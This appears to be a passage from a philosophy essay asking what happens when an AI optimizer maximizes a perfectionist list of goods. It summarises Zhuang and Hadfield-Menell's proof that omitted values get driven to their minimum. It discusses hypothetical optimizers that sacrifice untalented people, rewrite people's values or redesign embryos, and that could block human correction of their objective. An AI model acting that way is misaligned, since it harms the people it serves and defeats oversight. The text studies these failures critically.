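Under the simple sum, moving a unit from knowledge to domination always adds 0.1 to the score, so the optimizer keeps moving units until none are left. The resulting life scores 110, while a life divided among the three real goods scores 100. The result is very sensitive to small errors. If the designers had rated domination at 0.9, the optimizer would have given it no units.

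Adding square roots is a simple model of Hurka's preference for balance, because each extra unit of a good counts for less the more of it a person has. This limits the damage, but domination still gets the largest share.

Multiplying limits the damage a little more. The higher yield of domination multiplies every possible score by 1.1, so it doesn't change which division is best. But a zero anywhere makes the whole product zero, so a learned and athletic woman who has never dominated anyone scores zero. The rule treats every item on the list as indispensable, so it protects the mistaken item along with the real goods. Philosophers have taken views with this structure seriously. Parfit suggested that knowledge without any pleasure in it, and pleasure that isn't taken in a good such as knowledge, may each have little or no value.

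Passive enjoyment gets nothing under any of the rules, because giving it anything would take from something that raises the score. The optimizer would allow rest only where it helped people learn or train.

The designers could add pleasure to the list. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, considers a theory that balances pleasure against goods like knowledge. He admits that it could, in principle, count a life with an immense amount of pleasure and nothing else as ideal, but he thinks it would favour a mixture for most people in most circumstances. That is reassuring only while those circumstances last, and a powerful optimizer could make one good so easy to produce that the extreme life became possible.

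Domination also requires people to dominate, and if the optimizer added up everyone's development, it would have to subtract whatever those people lost. But it would record only a small loss if they had little talent for anything on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point without assuming the list is mistaken, noting that a purely maximizing perfectionism could in principle sacrifice people with little potential for the sake of people with a great deal.

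### Goods missing from the list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models omissions like this mathematically. A person cares about several features of the world and always wants more of each, but limited resources force her to trade them off. She gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the features, and the robot changes the world step by step to raise its score on that objective.

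Their example is a company that recommends content online. It cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the company's objective includes only revenue and engagement.

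Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, and that no amount can fall below zero. The overall value is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the overall value rises to its maximum of 20, when there are 5 units of each good. But the system's own score is still rising, so it keeps shifting resources. It ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for an overall value of 14.1, below the initial 16.

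Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every feature its objective doesn't mention will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could still lower one of those features slightly and use the freed resources to raise its score. The lowest possible level may be tolerable. But they also prove a stronger result for worlds where a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. For any level of overall value we name, the robot will push the value below it if even one unmentioned feature can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete list of features, however long, and whatever method the robot uses.

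For perfectionism, the result means that some omissions matter much more than others. Passive enjoyment can't fall below zero, and a life without it may still be worth living, but pain can get far worse before it reaches any limit. Hurka's 1993 theory gave no intrinsic value to pleasure or the absence of pain, and in *Value Theory* Hurka asks whether a person in pain could still develop her human nature. If she can, an optimizer following the 1993 theory would accept any amount of pain in exchange for slightly more knowledge, as long as the pain left her reason and health intact.

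The model also assumes that everything on the robot's list is valuable. The designers who listed domination made a different mistake by including a bad trait, and maximizing a bad trait can do harm from the first step, without the early gains in the recommendation example.

One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to forbid the robot to change any feature that isn't in its objective, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. But someone would have to list the features the robot must leave alone, and if people could list everything they cared about, they wouldn't need the remedy.

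The other remedy is to let the person replace the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the features that matter most to her at the margin. This works as long as the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than she can react, or interfere with her ability to correct it. In the perfectionist case, people would notice that they never rested and tell the robot to add rest to the list. This is the fine-tuning that von Kriegstein criticized. It doesn't support the Perfection Principle, but it is a sensible way to limit harm.

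### If the optimizer can change people

Correcting mistakes depends on people noticing what they have lost, and an optimizer that could change what people notice or want could prevent that. It could also raise its score by making people easier to perfect. Hurka, Kraut and Dorsey wrote about people as they are, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their definitions, assuming the optimizer maximizes whatever each of them counts as flourishing.

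| Change | Essence (Hurka) | Development (Kraut) | Valuing (Dorsey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove adults' taste for rest and company | Rewards it if they reason more | Forbids it if it stunts their emotional or social powers | Permits it, since they no longer value these things |
| Make adults want only what they already have | Forbids it, since they achieve less | Forbids it, since they leave powers unused | Rewards it, unless the new values are inappropriate |
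| Design embryos with a few simple powers | Forbids it, since they would reason less | Depends on how we measure development | Rewards it if they grow up to value things that are easy to get |

Hurka's theory protects what is essential to human beings and very little else. If the optimizer removed someone's capacity to reason, the result wouldn't be a human being on his account, so it would add nothing to the total. Uploading people's minds to computers wouldn't help, because he thinks humans essentially have bodies. But pleasure isn't part of the human essence, and friendship matters only for the knowledge and shared plans it involves. The optimizer could therefore turn people into tireless planners who never got bored or lonely. Since his measures are formal and ignore what a plan is about, a plan to count blades of grass might qualify if enough people took part.

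Kraut's developmental theory protects more of an adult's life, because it counts her emotional, sensory and social powers equally with her reason. An optimizer maximizing it would also gain nothing by giving her new senses, since these aren't among the powers she naturally had at an early stage.

Altering embryos is a harder case for Kraut. A child whose genes had been changed so that she had no social powers could grow up alone without failing to develop any power she had. An optimizer that scored how fully each creature developed its own powers would do best to design people with a few simple ones, while an optimizer that scored the total amount of development would do best to give them as many as possible. Kraut's definition doesn't say which measure to use. He could answer that the altered child is still human and lacks something that belongs to a human life, but he would then need Thompson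 and Foot's view that a creature's life form sets the standard for judging it.

**Valuing.** Dorsey's theory would favor changing what people value, which is the change most people would find most disturbing. A woman who values hearing Beethoven's Ninth does well only if she hears it. Instead of arranging that, the optimizer could make her value, for her own sake, sitting in her chair. Her values would fit together and she would always get what she values, and Dorsey doesn't count a change of values over time as a fault.

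Hurka describes the same difficulty for desire theories. If what is good is having a desire and getting what you want, people should form strong desires that are sure to be satisfied, such as the desire that grass be green. Most desire theorists avoid this by saying that the good thing is whatever the person wants, and that her wanting it is only a condition of its being good. Their theory then gives people a reason to form a new desire only when it would help them satisfy more fundamental ones. Dorsey can't easily say the same, because he thinks flourishing as a valuer is itself good for a person. He could call the new values inappropriate, but he leaves open whether there are any facts about what is appropriate.

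### Can perfectionists limit the optimizer?

One reply is that nobody can give another person most perfectionist goods directly. If a machine writes a woman's novel for her, the novel is not her achievement, and the machine can't give her a friendship unless she takes part in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such limits led Kant to deny that anyone could have a duty to promote other people's perfection.

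The reply excludes the crudest methods, but according to the same entry, we can still help other people by improving the conditions in which they develop. An optimizer could do this very thoroughly, by choosing what a girl reads and whom she meets, and by altering her genes before birth to make her studious. She would then direct herself at every step, but towards goals the optimizer had arranged for her.

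A perfectionist can object only if the list includes independence from this kind of influence. As Hurka says, whether perfectionism favours liberty depends largely on which goods it recognizes, and autonomy may be one of them. But then the perfectionist has to find a reason in human nature for including autonomy. Hurka's own account of practical rationality includes only the capacity to form intentions and carry them out, which the studious girl exercises very well.

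A different reply is that the optimizer could stop maximizing and aim for an adequate level of each capacity. In the example of the hundred units, suppose an adequate level is 20 units of perfection in each of the four capacities. Reaching it takes 60 of the hundred units for the three real goods and 18.2 for domination, which leaves 21.8 that the person could spend on idle afternoons. But domination still gets nearly a fifth of her life, and the optimizer has no reason of its own to leave her the spare units. If it was unsure whether it had measured her knowledge correctly, it could spend them on checking.

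Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, argues that thresholds don't suit perfectionist goods. He imagines a Bach or an Einstein who can reach any reasonable threshold with a small effort. A threshold theory implies that he has no duty to develop his talents further, and Hurka finds this unacceptable even if we ignore what other people would gain from his work. Thresholds suit pleasure better. If you have had a good lunch and feel fine, nobody does wrong by not fetching you a chocolate bar. So thresholds work best for passive enjoyment, the good that the designers forgot. A theory that sets thresholds for knowledge and achievement also gives up the ideal of developing human nature as fully as possible, which was much of perfectionism's original appeal.

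Hurka also considers a rule that requires only a result reasonably close to the best available. With a 10% margin, any life that scores at least 99 out of a possible 110 would pass. A life without domination could pass, since it can score 100, but so could a life of nothing but domination. Hurka finds the rule less objectionable for achievement than for pain, where it would let us relieve only part of someone's agony when we could relieve all of it without giving anything up.

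The remaining reply is to treat perfectionism as one principle among several, which Rawls noted people often do. The other principles might forbid harming some people to perfect others, require a fair distribution of resources, or let people favour their own projects. An optimizer that had to obey them couldn't sacrifice the untalented or rewrite an adult's values without her consent.

This is probably the best protection of the three, but it comes from the other principles, not from human nature. According to Haji, Hurka wanted his 1993 theory to be deep and general enough to serve as the basis of all moral claims. A perfectionist who relies on separate principles has abandoned that aim. Someone also has to write these principles, and they can have gaps too. For example, a rule against changing people without their consent wouldn't protect embryos, which can neither give nor refuse consent.
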